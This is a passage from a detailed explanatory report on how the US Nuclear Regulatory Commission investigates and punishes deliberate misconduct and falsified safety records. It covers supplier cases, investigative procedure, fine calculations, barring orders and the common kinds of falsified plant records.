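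The analogy is useful but imperfect, because the FCC's power extends to whatever its functions require, while section 161i covers activities that the Act authorises, which is arguably narrower. The NRC also had to deal with *Reynolds v. United States*, a 1960 appeals court decision that examined section 161i in detail and described it as a power over private licensees. The NRC argued that the court's use of the word "licensee" was incidental because the case concerned the government's own bomb tests.

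NEI disputed the second step in its comments on the 1996 proposal. It argued that Congress had given the NRC power over people without licences only through limited exceptions, and that section 161i does not contain the phrase "any person". It also thought the general criminal law on false statements was a sufficient deterrent. The NRC replied that this law covers lies but not other deliberate misconduct, and that the agency was more likely to use civil penalties because they are less drastic.

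The NRC's argument is strong for people who work at a plant. Testing a valve and signing the record are part of running a reactor, an activity the Act authorises. A power to govern an activity would be of little use if it did not cover the people who carry it out.

The argument is weaker for distant suppliers, whose own work, such as mixing cement, doesn't require an NRC licence. In 1990 the NRC addressed this by defining "licensed activity" to include all the work that enables a licensee to operate, on site or off. But it also described the term as "coextensive with the Commission's jurisdiction", so using the term to establish that jurisdiction would be circular. The final rule covers only suppliers who knowingly provide something related to licensed activity. This makes the rule fairer, because these suppliers know they have entered a regulated business, but it can't give the NRC authority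 that Congress did not grant.

The legal basis for fines is less certain than for orders, because fines depend on the third and fourth steps as well as the first two. The NRC also grew more cautious about them. In 1990 it wrote that with a direct prohibition it "will then be able to" fine unlicensed individuals under section 234. By 1998 it wrote only that it "may be able to" do so.

### Five Star Products

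The first major dispute with a supplier involved Five Star Products of Fairfield, Connecticut, which had sold grout and concrete to nuclear plants for about 20 years. A sister company, Construction Products Research, tested the materials, and Five Star's certificates allowed plants to use them in safety systems without further tests. The dispute began in the summer of 1992, when Edward Holub, the testing company's research director, told the NRC in confidence that the company was not testing the materials properly.

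NRC inspectors arrived unannounced that August. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances* (1993), H. Nash Babcock, the testing company's president, refused to let them into the laboratory and asked them to leave before they had finished reading the company's documents. About two weeks later, NRC staff and US Marshals seized records under a criminal search warrant.

The testing company dismissed Holub in January 1993, and the NRC issued a subpoena for records of the dismissal. The two companies objected that the relevant law protected employees of "contractors", and that the companies were only "suppliers". In October the Commission rejected the distinction. It reasoned that a plant and a supplier make a contract whenever the supplier fills a purchase order, and that bad grout is just as dangerous from a firm with no long-term relationship with the plant. It held that "contractor"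 includes at least the vendors and suppliers that make and sell materials for licensees' use and certify that the materials meet the NRC's quality standards.

This decision interpreted the NRC's whistleblower rule, 10 CFR 50.7. The misconduct rule explicitly mentions suppliers, so it did not need a similar interpretation to cover them. The Commission addressed the misconduct rule in a second dispute, when three employees of the companies resisted subpoenas to testify. The NRC's *In the Matter of Henry Allen, Diane Marrone, and Susan Settino* (1994) states that the rule "clearly applies" to suppliers and their employees. But the employees had conceded this point, so the Commission did not have to defend it. Neither decision settled whether Congress had given the NRC power to punish suppliers.

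The testing company refused to comply with the first subpoena, so the government asked a federal court to enforce it. The court did, and the companies appealed. In January 1996 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the NRC could demand the records because it had broad power to investigate. Cordes (1996), in *Litigation Report*, noted that the court did not decide whether the agency could enforce its rules against suppliers, leaving that question for later if the NRC ever used the information. In June the companies asked the Supreme Court to require an answer to that question first, Cordes reported that month. The NRC completed its investigation of the dismissal in September 1997 and cited both companies for violating the whistleblower rule.

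### Thermal Science

The misconduct rule itself was at issue in the dispute with Thermal Science, a St Louis company that made a fire barrier called Thermo-Lag. Plants installed the barrier around equipment and wiring. It was supposed to ensure that at least one set of the equipment needed to shut down the reactor would still work during a fire.

The NRC had questioned the company about Thermo-Lag, and investigators found inconsistencies in test reports and other documents it submitted. In October 1996, the NRC accused the company of deliberate misconduct in its answers (*Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties*, 1996). The agency proposed the maximum fine, $100,000 for each of nine violations, or $900,000 in total. It said that the company had kept submitting inaccurate information long after learning of the NRC's concerns, and had profited from selling a barrier that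 it had not tested adequately. Because the accuracy rule does not cover suppliers, the NRC had to allege that the company knew its statements were wrong.

The company sued for an injunction to stop the proceedings, and the case reached the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Thermal Science, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1999). Meanwhile, in May 1999, NRC staff rejected the company's protest and ordered it to pay the full fine. That December, the company agreed to pay a third of it, according to the NRC's *Thermal Science Agrees to $300,000 Settlement with Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1999). Because of the settlement, no court would review the fine.

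Suppliers have found it hard to get a ruling on the NRC's authority earlier in the process. In another case from January 1996, General Atomics, which held no licence for a contaminated site in Oklahoma, tried to stop the NRC from pursuing it for the clean-up. Cordes reported that the Ninth Circuit refused to intervene, on the grounds that courts should rarely review an agency's jurisdiction before its final decision. A supplier may therefore have to go through the agency's whole process before it can contest the NRC's power to fine it in court, and settling for a reduced amount can easily be cheaper.

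## How does an allegation become a finding of wrongdoing?

Before the NRC can punish anyone under the misconduct rule, it has to establish what happened and what the person knew. Suppose a guard at a nuclear plant phones the agency to say that a colleague signs the fire patrol log without walking the patrols. The claim will go to a review board, then to criminal investigators and the agency's lawyers, and possibly to the Justice Department. A decision could easily take more than a year.

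### The first report

The guard has made an allegation. The NRC's *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report* quotes the agency's definition, which covers any unverified assertion of "impropriety or inadequacy associated with NRC regulated activities." Someone who says a pump is badly maintained has also made an allegation, even without accusing anyone of dishonesty. In 2023, wrongdoing accounted for 12% of the reactor-related concerns the NRC received, not counting those it filed under falsification or counterfeit parts.

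The NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector* describes the part of the agency that now handles allegations. Specialist staff there assess whether a claim is valid and how much it matters for safety. They also coordinate the Allegation Review Board, a panel of NRC managers and specialists that decides how to follow up. The board can send inspectors, ask the plant to look into the matter, or request an investigation. Asking the plant is risky if its managers may be involved, because the request warns them and gives them time to alter records.

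An investigation is appropriate when the alleged facts, if true, suggest that someone willfully broke a requirement. If the guard had reported only that a patrol was missed because of a scheduling mistake, inspectors could deal with it. But signing for a patrol that never happened suggests the signer knew the entry was false.

Some investigations begin without a report from an insider. In one recent case, NRC inspectors noticed inconsistencies in a licensee's records of its yearly coordination with local police. Investigators then found that the radiation safety officer had deliberately failed to coordinate with the police. The NRC's staff can also ask investigators for an "assist", a brief inquiry into a concern that involves no specific accusation, but an assist does not end in a finding.

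The person who reports wrongdoing may have taken part in it. People who know a lot about falsified records have sometimes helped falsify them, and they may stay silent if they expect to be punished. The NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) lists a new topic, added in July, on how to treat people who report wrongdoing after engaging in deliberate misconduct themselves.

### The investigators

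For more than 40 years these cases went to the Office of Investigations, which became a division of a larger office in 2026. Its agents are career criminal investigators. Many came from agencies such as the FBI, the Secret Service and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, and in 2025 they averaged nearly two decades of federal law enforcement experience, according to the NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. They can investigate licensees, applicants, contractors, vendors and the people who work for them, but not the NRC's own employees.

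The NRC announced the office on 20 April 1982, with support from Congress and the Justice Department, to improve its ability "to perform credible, thorough, timely and objective investigations". Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026) recounts that the office took over work from the Office of Inspection and Enforcement. A separate office may help because proving intent takes different skills from checking a weld, and because inspectors would find it awkward to investigate plant staff for lying while relying on them for information every day.

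### Proving that an entry was false, and that its author knew

Section 161c of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC take testimony under oath and issue subpoenas for witnesses and documents. In the fire patrol case, investigators would probably collect the records first. The log might show a patrol of the cable room at 2 a.m., while the door's card reader shows that nobody entered between midnight and 6 a.m.

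This proves the entry is false, but not that the guard knew it. Perhaps he thought checking the room by camera counted as a patrol, or perhaps he signed for a partner who had told him the round was done. Investigators need evidence that rules out such explanations. A training record might show that an instructor had taught him to walk through the room. A supervisor might have warned him about the same thing a month earlier, or the guard might have joked in an email about sleeping through his rounds. Investigators would then interview him under oath. If the door log contradicted his account, that would also be evidence that he had something to hide.

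The distinction was decisive in one investigation described in the 2025 annual report. Trainee reactor operators were accused of deliberately signing off on watches they had not completed. Investigators found "widespread misunderstanding of the applicable regulatory requirements" and too little evidence of wrongdoing, so they did not substantiate the allegation. The company could still be in breach of the accuracy rule if the training records were materially inaccurate.

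### What "substantiated" means

At the end of an investigation, the investigators write a report that either substantiates the allegation of wrongdoing or does not. They can substantiate it only if they find that someone acted willfully. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report Calendar Year 2024* defines willfulness as either deliberate misconduct or careless disregard.

Substantiation therefore covers more than the misconduct rule, which requires knowledge. If the guard was only reckless about whether his log was accurate, investigators could substantiate the allegation even though he might not have broken that rule. Reactor operators are in a different position because they hold personal licences. In another case from the 2025 report, investigators found that a senior operator had deliberately put inaccurate documents into the plant's system for correcting problems and another operator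 had bypassed procedural steps with careless disregard. The NRC issued notices of violation to two former licensed operators for willful actions.

A substantiated allegation is also not yet a formal violation. Enforcement staff and lawyers must still decide whether the facts that investigators established break a rule, and whether to act. If the accused person contests the result at a hearing, the NRC's staff must prove their case by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely than not to be true. A criminal court would require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The difference matters a good deal in cases about what someone knew, because people seldom confess and the decision-maker has to infer what the person was thinking. The door log, the training record and the supervisor's warning could easily meet the NRC's standard and still leave a jury with reasonable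 doubt.

### From the report to a decision

If the evidence suggests a crime, the NRC can refer the case to the Justice Department. The remaining steps can take more than a year, as they did in a case involving Mistras, a contractor whose employees falsified calibration certificates for test equipment used at nuclear plants. The NRC referred two investigations to the department's environmental crimes lawyers in August 2022. Early in 2023 the lawyers sent two employees target letters, which warn people that they may face charges. Both gave proffer interviews, in which suspects tell prosecutors what they know, usually in the hope of a deal. They pleaded guilty that October. In January 2024 one received a five-year ban from NRC-licensed work and the other a two-year ban.

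The NRC then turned to the company. Before this step, an enforcement panel of agency staff normally reviews the investigators' report and decides whether action seems warranted. If it does, the NRC can invite the company or individual to a predecisional enforcement conference, where they can dispute the facts or explain what they have done to fix the problem. These conferences are usually public, but the NRC normally closes them if it is considering action against an individual or relying on an unreleased investigation report. Closing them protects people who may turn out to be innocent, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the evidence held up.

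The NRC may instead offer mediation before the conference, after it proposes a penalty, or after it imposes a fine but before anyone requests a hearing. A neutral mediator helps the two sides negotiate but cannot decide the case. If the sides agree, the NRC normally puts the terms into a binding confirmatory order.

Mistras took this route, meeting the NRC for mediation in March 2024 and receiving a confirmatory order in May, 21 months after the referral to the Justice Department. In return for the company's commitments, the NRC agreed not to cite the violation or propose a fine. The agency argues that mediation typically produces broader corrective action than ordinary enforcement. That is a reasonable trade if the aim is to prevent a repeat, but it can leave a company with no formal violation on its record even though its employees admitted the falsification in court.

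### How many cases, and how many hold up

Investigators opened 90 cases in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and 34 of these were assists.

| Cases opened, by fiscal year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected material false statements | 6 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Retaliation against whistleblowers | 11 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 |
| Other violations | 21 | 19 | 20 | 26 | 22 |
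| Assists to staff | 27 | 28 | 36 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 65 | 70 | 82 | 82 | 90 |

The increase follows a slump during the pandemic. The office handled 137 cases in 2025, including those left over from the year before, compared with 195 in 2018, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026). (The law firm also reports a 57% fall in false-statement cases in 2025, but the NRC's figures show a 57% rise.)

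Most investigations do not substantiate wrongdoing. In calendar year 2024, the office substantiated willfulness in 9 of 50 cases, or 18%. The rate was higher in fiscal year 2016, when the office substantiated willfulness in 41 investigations out of 137 closed cases, or 30%, according to the National Law Review. The 2016 rate for investigations alone was probably higher still, because closed cases usually include assists. The published figures do not show why the rate fell. Allegations may have become weaker, or investigators more demanding.

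Morgan Lewis noted that the 2025 annual report omits the number of substantiated cases, which earlier reports had included. The report says instead that all 62 completed investigations gathered enough information "to substantiate or not substantiate" the allegations, which would be true however many were substantiated.

The report also does not give the share of investigations that began with an allegation. Retaliation cases made up 23 of the 56 investigations opened in 2025, and these nearly always start with a complaint from the person who claims to have suffered the retaliation. So at least two-fifths of new investigations probably began with an allegation, and the share could be much higher.

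### The five-year limit

The office finished all 62 investigations in 2025 within 12 months. Deciding what to do about the findings takes longer than in other cases. In 2024 the NRC took an average of 229 days to issue an enforcement action based on an investigation, compared with 101 days for other escalated (more serious) cases. The slowest action based on an investigation took 296 days, within the agency's 330-day target.

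These figures leave out part of the time a case takes. The NRC measures timeliness from the date the enforcement staff receive the investigators' report or the date the Justice Department declines to prosecute, whichever is later, so a case can count as timely even if prosecutors held it for two years.

A general federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 2462, sets a stricter legal deadline, giving agencies five years to start proceedings for a civil fine. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), a securities fraud case, the Supreme Court held that the five years start when the misconduct occurs, not when the government discovers it.

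Suppose the guard falsified his log on 1 January 2022 and his colleague reported it three years later. If the investigation takes a year and the enforcement decision takes the average 229 days, the NRC will be ready to act in August 2026, a little over four months before the deadline. If prosecutors hold the case for six months before declining it, the NRC will miss the deadline unless it acts sooner or the other side agrees to an extension. Someone who hides a false record for five years may escape a fine. It is less clear whether the deadline applies to bans, because the statute covers penalties and the NRC can argue that a ban protects the public rather than punishing anyone.

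Delay can also help the accused in a smaller way. Under the *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Manual* (2024), if the enforcement policy changes after the agency identifies a problem, staff consider both versions and typically apply the more lenient one. The February 2026 revision changed the guidance on some actions against individuals, so this practice could affect cases open at the time.

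### Complaints from the people under investigation

One dispute about fairness concerned the lawyers whom companies often provide for employees the NRC wants to interview. The same lawyer may also represent the company. The NRC worried that employees would be less candid in front of their employer's lawyer, so in 1990 it adopted a rule that let investigators exclude such lawyers from interviews under subpoena. Reactor operators objected that this took away their choice of counsel. In *Professional Reactor Operator Society v. NRC* (1991), a federal appeals court agreed and struck down that part of the rule. The NRC rewrote it to allow exclusion only with concrete evidence that the lawyer's presence would obstruct the investigation.

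Both sides had a point. A guard who might lose his career needs a lawyer he trusts, but a guard who wants to say that his supervisor told him to skip patrols might not do so with the supervisor's lawyer present.

Other complaints are about the burden of investigations. The National Law Review article said that investigators were interviewing more witnesses and demanding more documents than before, even in simple cases. It said that this was especially hard on companies licensed to use nuclear materials, which had less experience of investigations than reactor operators. The average length of a case did fall by 18% in 2025. The office's own senior staff also review a random sample of 20 closed cases each year, and the 2025 review found nothing that called the office's professional standards into question. Because the office is reviewing its own work, this is weak evidence that investigators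 treat people fairly.

### The 2026 reorganisation

The office lost its separate status in 2026. Its investigators now form a division of the new Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector, which also runs reactor inspections. The NRC explained in an April notice, *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector*, that about 70% of the investigators' work concerned reactors. The NRC attributed the wider reorganisation to Executive Order 14300 and to the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up nuclear licensing.

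The NRC has also eliminated its separate Office of Enforcement, moving the staff to the chief inspector's office and the office that oversees nuclear materials. It conceded that this arrangement might be somewhat less efficient but expected enforcement staff to work more closely with inspectors and licensing reviewers.

The investigators' role has barely changed. The current description of their duties repeats most of the wording of the NRC's *Investigations*, which dates from before the move, and they can still issue subpoenas and refer cases to prosecutors. Thomas Ashley, who directed the old office, leads the new division. Two field offices now lead investigations, down from four. The effect on staffing is unclear because the NRC's descriptions of the new structure do not give the number of investigators.

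The main concern with the reorganization is that it makes investigators less independent. In 1982 the NRC separated investigations from the office that carried out inspections, but it has now put inspection, investigation and much of enforcement back under one director. An investigation that found inspectors had overlooked years of false records would embarrass the investigators' own director. The NRC says the division will remain independent and objective, but it has removed part of the separation that helped keep it so.

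The arrangement also fits materials cases poorly, because investigators of suspected lies at a hospital now report to the NRC's chief reactor inspector. Companies and hospitals that use nuclear materials received 46 of the NRC's 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025, while operating reactors received 23, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

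## What penalties follow for the company and for the person?

A company that gives the NRC false information usually receives a formal notice and often pays no fine. An employee who deliberately lies can lose the right to work in the industry for five years.

### Grading a false statement

The NRC's severity levels run from I, for violations with serious actual or potential consequences, down to IV, for those of little more than minor concern. Only levels I to III normally lead to a fine. For inaccurate information, the level depends mostly on what the NRC would have done if it had known the truth and on whether a licensee official (broadly, a supervisor or above) was at fault. The examples in the enforcement policy of the NRC (2025) amount to a grid:

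| With correct information, the NRC would probably have... | Inaccurate, but not willfully | A licensee official lied or showed careless disregard |
|---|---|---|
| ordered work to stop or taken other immediate action | Level II | Level I |
| reconsidered a regulatory position or begun a substantial further inquiry | Level III | Level II |

Willfulness therefore raises the violation's severity by one level. The policy's February 2026 revision changed severity examples in several other areas, but the NRC did not list the examples for inaccurate information among the changes.

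In the example of the plant that misreported the thinnest reading on a cooling pipe because a clerk swapped two digits, the correct figure would probably have changed the NRC's decision. The error is therefore now a level III violation, one step less severe than under the 1987 examples. It is level II if the manager signed the letter knowing or suspecting that the figure was wrong, because the grid treats knowledge and recklessness alike. The misconduct rule does not cover recklessness, so a reckless manager can raise the severity of the company's violation without being personally liable under that rule.

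The grid's right-hand column does not cover a false entry by an ordinary technician. In that case the NRC weighs the technician's position and training, the intent, any gain from the lie and the importance of the underlying problem. It typically considers willful violations for level III or above. But it can decline to cite a less serious one if the company reported it promptly, the violator was a junior employee acting alone, and the company responded firmly enough to deter others, which gives companies a good reason to report junior employees who lie.

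For reactor operators, the NRC grades most violations by colour, from green to red, according to the risk to safety or security, and it doesn't normally fine companies for these unless there were actual consequences. False information and willful violations get severity levels instead and can lead to fines even if nothing at the plant went wrong, because the agency can't respond to a problem that a false record conceals.

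### Calculating the fine

The NRC starts with a base penalty for the type of licensee. For a power reactor it is $360,000 at level I, 80% of that at level II and 50% at level III. The NRC then usually decides whether to charge the company nothing, the base amount or double by asking whether the company deserves credit for finding the problem and whether it corrected the problem promptly and thoroughly.

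If the pipe manager lied, the violation is level II and the base fine is 80% of $360,000, or $288,000:

| | Prompt, thorough correction | Inadequate correction |
|---|---|---|
| Company gets credit for finding the problem | No fine | $288,000 |
| Company gets no credit | $288,000 | $576,000, cut to $372,240 by the legal maximum |

The NRC would treat the same error more leniently if it were innocent. If a level III violation is not willful and is the company's first serious violation in about two years, the NRC doesn't consider who found it. The company pays nothing if it fixes the problem properly and $180,000 if it doesn't.

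The legal maximum is $372,240 per violation for each day it continues. In June the NRC (2026) announced that the figure would not rise this year because a government shutdown had prevented the publication of the inflation data needed to adjust it. The base amount is supposed to be the maximum rounded down to the nearest $10,000, which would now be $370,000. The August 2025 policy still gave $360,000, which is the rounded form of the previous maximum, $362,814, listed in the NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). Using $370,000 would add only $8,000 to the $288,000.

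Doubling the base amount adds little to the penalty for the worst violations by reactor operators, because the maximum is only slightly higher than the base. At level I, a company that neither found the problem nor fixed it properly pays at most $12,240 more than one that fixed it properly but did not find it.

These sums are small next to the income from a reactor. A 1,000-megawatt reactor at full power produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, it earns $960,000 a day, so the maximum fine for a single day's violation equals a little over nine hours of revenue. If replacing the pipe required a two-day shutdown, the plant would lose $1.92 million in sales, about five times the maximum fine. The expected fine is smaller still, because the lie might not be discovered.

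The NRC can raise the total fine in two ways. It can cite several violations at once, as it did with nine against Thermal Science. It can also fine a company for each day a violation continues, if the violation is level III or above and the company knew about it and had a clear opportunity to correct it but didn't. Thirty days at the maximum would come to about $11.2 million, enough to affect most managers' decisions. But the staff must consult the Commission before proposing daily fines.

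Base fines are far lower for smaller licensees, at $36,000 for contractors and industrial radiographers, who use radiation to inspect welds, and $18,000 for most hospitals and universities. The NRC sets them mainly by the potential harm and secondly by ability to pay. That makes sense for a hospital with a few radioactive sources, but less so for a contractor whose false test certificates could affect safety equipment at a dozen reactors. The contractor's base fine is a tenth of what any one of those plants would face.

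In practice the NRC seldom imposes large fines. Morgan Lewis reported that the NRC proposed 12 fines in 2025, totaling $203,400, less than the base fine for one level II violation at a reactor. Two of the 12 involved willfulness, and none of the 12 was against a reactor operator. In 79% of the year's escalated actions, the NRC issued a notice of violation without a fine. The agency regards this as a good sign because it suggests that most companies find and fix their own violations. This is plausible, since the fine calculation rewards companies for doing so, but the figures don't count violations that nobody found.

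The NRC doesn't intend fines to put a company out of business. When it wants to stop an activity, it issues an order, which can modify, suspend or revoke a licence. The threat of a shutdown deters a reactor operator much more than a fine does.

### The TRISO-X settlement

A confirmatory order, the usual result of a successful mediation, can also cost more than a fine. A recent one, over bad welds, involved TRISO-X, which is building a nuclear fuel plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Nobody accused the company of lying, but the NRC offers the same mediation process in many cases of wrongdoing.

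According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC order makes TRISO-X weld corrective actions binding at Oak Ridge site* (2026), inspectors visited in March 2026, less than a month after the NRC licensed the plant. They found that the company had approved welding methods that produced welds smaller than the construction code required. For about six weeks, it had also missed required inspections of welds on diagonal braces. The two sides held mediation sessions in July and August, and the NRC issued the order on 21 October.

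TRISO-X had 30 days to show that certain existing welds met the code, except any it chose to rework or replace. If the NRC concludes that the company failed to show this, TRISO-X must repair, replace or redesign all of those welds within six months. It also agreed to train staff, compare its practices with those of outside organisations, and present the lessons at an NRC conference. In return, the NRC issued no notice of violation and no fine.

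The fine would probably have been modest. The highest base amount for any fuel fabricator is $180,000, and a level III violation would carry half that. Rebuilding part of a steel frame could easily cost more, and the order also addresses the danger itself, which a fine does not. Such an order works well for welds because an engineer can measure them afterwards. Checking whether a company has become more honest is harder, so a settlement over false records has to rely on indirect measures such as training and audits.

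The NRC may refuse to mediate if the Justice Department is heavily involved or if the conduct was especially egregious. Mediation is confidential, but the agency normally publishes the resulting order.

### What the NRC can do to a person

The NRC normally punishes an unlicensed person only for deliberate misconduct, and usually only if the violation had some actual or potential significance for safety or security. It typically takes no action against an employee when bad training or inadequate procedures caused the violation.

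The mildest formal sanction is a notice of violation. It imposes no fine or ban, but the agency normally publishes it under the person's name. For example, the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals* (2025) lists a level III notice that Jerome Case received in July 2025 for deliberate misconduct. Employers can find a notice by searching for the person's name, so even this sanction could damage a career.

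The NRC does not normally fine individuals, although it maintains that the Atomic Energy Act allows it to. The main exception is for people who release protected security information, for whom the base fine is $9,000. The NRC can also fine a supplier's directors and responsible officers if they deliberately fail to report a dangerous defect. A technician who falsifies a record is therefore unlikely to face a civil fine, though prosecutors can separately seek criminal penalties.

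The most important sanction is the barring order. When the NRC proposed the misconduct rule in 1990, it listed eight factors for deciding whether to issue an order against someone (text attached to Evans 2002, *Background Information*). Three concern the conduct: its safety consequences, what the wrongdoer or the company gained, and who discovered it. Two more are the person's rank and how closely anyone supervised them. A radiographer working alone in the field can hide a violation more easily than a member of a team at a power plant, so the NRC has more reason to worry about the radiographer's honesty. The other three are the wrongdoer's attitude, the employer's response, and how far management was to blame.

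The 2025 policy still lists five of the eight factors. It no longer lists supervision, the employer's response or who found the misconduct, though the list is not exhaustive. The two main factors are now the seriousness of the underlying violation and the person's position. If both are high, the NRC starts by considering a five-year ban, normally the maximum, which it can then shorten or, in significant cases, make permanent.

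An order can also impose conditions instead of a fixed term. In December 1995, the NRC barred H. Nash Babcock, Five Star Products and its sister testing company from supplying goods and services represented as meeting nuclear quality standards until they satisfied certain requirements. The grounds included the refusal to allow an inspection and inaccurate information that broke the misconduct rule, according to the NRC's *Enforcement Actions*, a compilation of orders and notices from the second half of 1999. Babcock and the companies later settled, so this dispute also ended without a ruling on the agency's power over suppliers.

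### Telling the next employer

A ban stops a wrongdoer from quietly moving to another plant, but only while it lasts. In 1990 the NRC expected most orders to require the person to tell prospective employers or customers in the industry about the order. The NRC could also require the old employer to tell anyone who asked for a reference about the order, which gives the company some protection against being sued for disclosing it.

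Many orders in the 1999 compilation have a different safeguard: a person who returns to licensed work within five years after the ban ends must notify the NRC the first time they do so. The agency can then arrange extra inspections or issue a further order. Anyone who violates an order may be fined or prosecuted.

Publishing the orders makes these duties depend less on the wrongdoer's honesty. In 1990 the NRC planned to publish each order in the Federal Register, issue a press release, and twice a year send every power reactor licensee a list of people under orders. It published regular printed compilations until 2000 and then relied on its website. The list helps employers, but a name can remain easy to find for decades, so the punishment can outlast the ban.

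### Losing the job before the hearing

A person who receives a barring order can ask for a hearing, and the order ordinarily doesn't take effect until there has been an opportunity to contest it. But the NRC can make an order effective immediately if safety or the public interest requires it, or if the violation was willful. The misconduct rule covers only deliberate acts, so the NRC can always cite willfulness when it alleges a breach of that rule. Even so, several of the bans in the 1999 compilation were not immediate.

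The NRC (2015) clarified how someone can challenge immediate effect. The process works as follows:

1. The person files a motion with evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".
2. NRC staff must then persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports the order and that it needed to take effect at once. An earlier licensing board had described adequate evidence as "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant)".
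3. The presiding officer can hear live witnesses, including cross-examination, but neither side can use subpoenas or formal discovery to obtain evidence from the other.
4. The presiding officer should generally decide within 15 days. The order stays in force in the meantime.

The clarification was mainly about the second step. The NRC had barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse plant, for five years, and a judge in his case worried that the old wording could be read as making the accused prove the order wrong. The NRC said that its staff had always carried the burden of proof and that it was only making the rule clearer.

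The procedure remains hard on the accused. The person has to answer quickly and without discovery of the agency's files, while the NRC's investigators may have spent a year gathering evidence. The standard of proof at this stage is also lower than at the full hearing, where staff must show that the misconduct more likely than not occurred. Someone can therefore lose a job on evidence that later proves too weak to uphold the order. The NRC acknowledged in 1992 that people might lose work while their cases were pending, but it gave priority to health and safety.

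That reasoning is strongest when the person could soon do harm, as with an operator who has disabled an alarm. It is weaker when the misconduct is several years old and the person has left the industry, because there is little harm left to prevent. The willfulness ground allows an order to take effect immediately in both cases.

Aharon Ben-Haim's case shows that a person can serve much of a ban before a licensing board rules on it. Ben-Haim was a consultant to Newark Medical Associates, whose licence application named a radiation safety officer who knew nothing about it and had never agreed to serve. The NRC barred him with immediate effect in July 1997 and set the term at five years a month later. He asked for a hearing that August. The licensing board cut the ban to three years in April 1999, but by then he had served almost 21 months of it.

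John and Lourdes Boschuk did better by settling. In April 1998 the NRC barred each of them for five years over inaccurate statements, destroyed records and other violations. They requested a hearing, and within four months a settlement halved both bans and removed the duty to notify the NRC afterwards. Neither outcome cleared anyone of wrongdoing, but they suggest that the length of a ban the NRC first imposes can be negotiated.

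### How many people, and which ones?

The NRC soon exceeded its 1990 forecast of fewer than five actions a year against unlicensed people. The 1999 compilation names 44 people under new orders or earlier ones still in effect, and 16 of them have case numbers from 1997. A few held their own licences, which the forecast didn't cover, but far too few to explain the difference. In the second half of 1999, the NRC added six people to the list of orders and sent notices of violation to another 15.

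Bans have since become much rarer. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* counts one prohibition order in 2024. The true number is probably a little higher, because the agency separately counts confirmatory orders, which can also contain bans. The bans on the two Mistras employees date from January 2024. The NRC's *2026 Individual Actions* (2026) listed no orders by mid-February and two notices, both for breaches of licence conditions. The decline since the 1990s may reflect more honest employees, fewer investigations, more settlements or a greater reluctance to punish individuals.

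The 1999 compilation also gives some idea of who receives orders. It is alphabetical, so the first 15 people are a reasonably arbitrary sample:

- Four had lied about their identity or criminal record to get into a plant.
- Two had continued radiography without a radiation meter after signs of a serious exposure, then lied to their employer about it. One received five years and the other three.
- Two were doctors, one of whom owned the Newark practice that Ben-Haim advised.
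- One was Babcock, the president of a testing company.
- One was a project manager at a metal fabricator, barred for five years for deliberately inaccurate statements about welding inside a spent fuel cask.
- One had directed the falsification of records of reactor cooling water samples, and also received five years.

The other four were Ben-Haim, the Boschuks and a man who had transferred radioactive gauges to someone not authorised to have them. He was barred for one year.

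The compilation describes none of the 15 as a senior executive of a company that ran reactors. The bosses among them ran small businesses, where the person who made the decision had often signed the paperwork too. At a large utility, many people handle a false statement before it reaches the NRC, and an executive at the end of that process can plausibly claim not to have known it was false. Because the misconduct rule requires knowledge, it is easier to apply to a technician who wrote a false number than to an executive who created the pressure to do so.

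Although five years is officially the normal maximum, 11 of the 15 initially received it, including some whose only recorded lie was about their own past.

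## How are safety records falsified at nuclear plants, and how is it found out?

Most of the records that NRC investigators find falsified are routine. A worker initials a sheet to show that he walked through a room, read a gauge or finished a step in a procedure when he hadn't. Investigators can often prove this with another record that he couldn't alter, such as data from the card reader on the door.

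### Four kinds of record

Fire-watch logs record the patrols a plant makes when part of its fire protection is out of service. The patrols temporarily replace the broken equipment, as the watchdog group POGO explains in *NRC Fines Nuclear Power Plant for Fire Safety Violation*. Someone walks through the area, typically every hour, looking for smoke, flames and anything that might ignite. Skipping a patrol leaves the area without the equipment or its substitute.

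Operators also walk set routes through the plant, taking readings and inspecting equipment. The purpose is to find and correct "degraded, abnormal, or undesirable" conditions, in the words of an NRC letter quoted by the Associated Press (2018). Control room instruments don't cover everything, so without these rounds a slow oil leak might go unnoticed until a pump fails.

Test and maintenance records matter most for standby equipment. An emergency pump sits idle nearly all the time, so the record of its last test may be the only evidence that it would start.

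Quality assurance documents concern the machinery less directly. For example, they show that an inspector was qualified or that the plant followed up a reported problem. In 2018 a senior technician at River Bend in Louisiana supervised an exam for an inspector who used magnetic particles to find flaws in metal. The technician thought he had lost the completed paper, so he copied the exam and filled in the answers himself. According to the NRC's *River Bend Station* (2021), the senior inspector who graded the exams noticed a discrepancy during his normal review. The technician lost his access to all of the company's nuclear sites, and the candidate had to take a different exam.

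The River Bend technician was hiding what he thought was his own mistake. With fire watches and rounds, people are usually tempted to falsify records because the work is tedious and almost always finds nothing. Hourly patrols for two months mean more than 1,400 visits to a room that will probably never catch fire. A guard who skips one and writes "no fire" has most likely recorded the right result, but he has removed the protection for that hour, and he can't know in advance when a fire will start.

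### The 1992 notice

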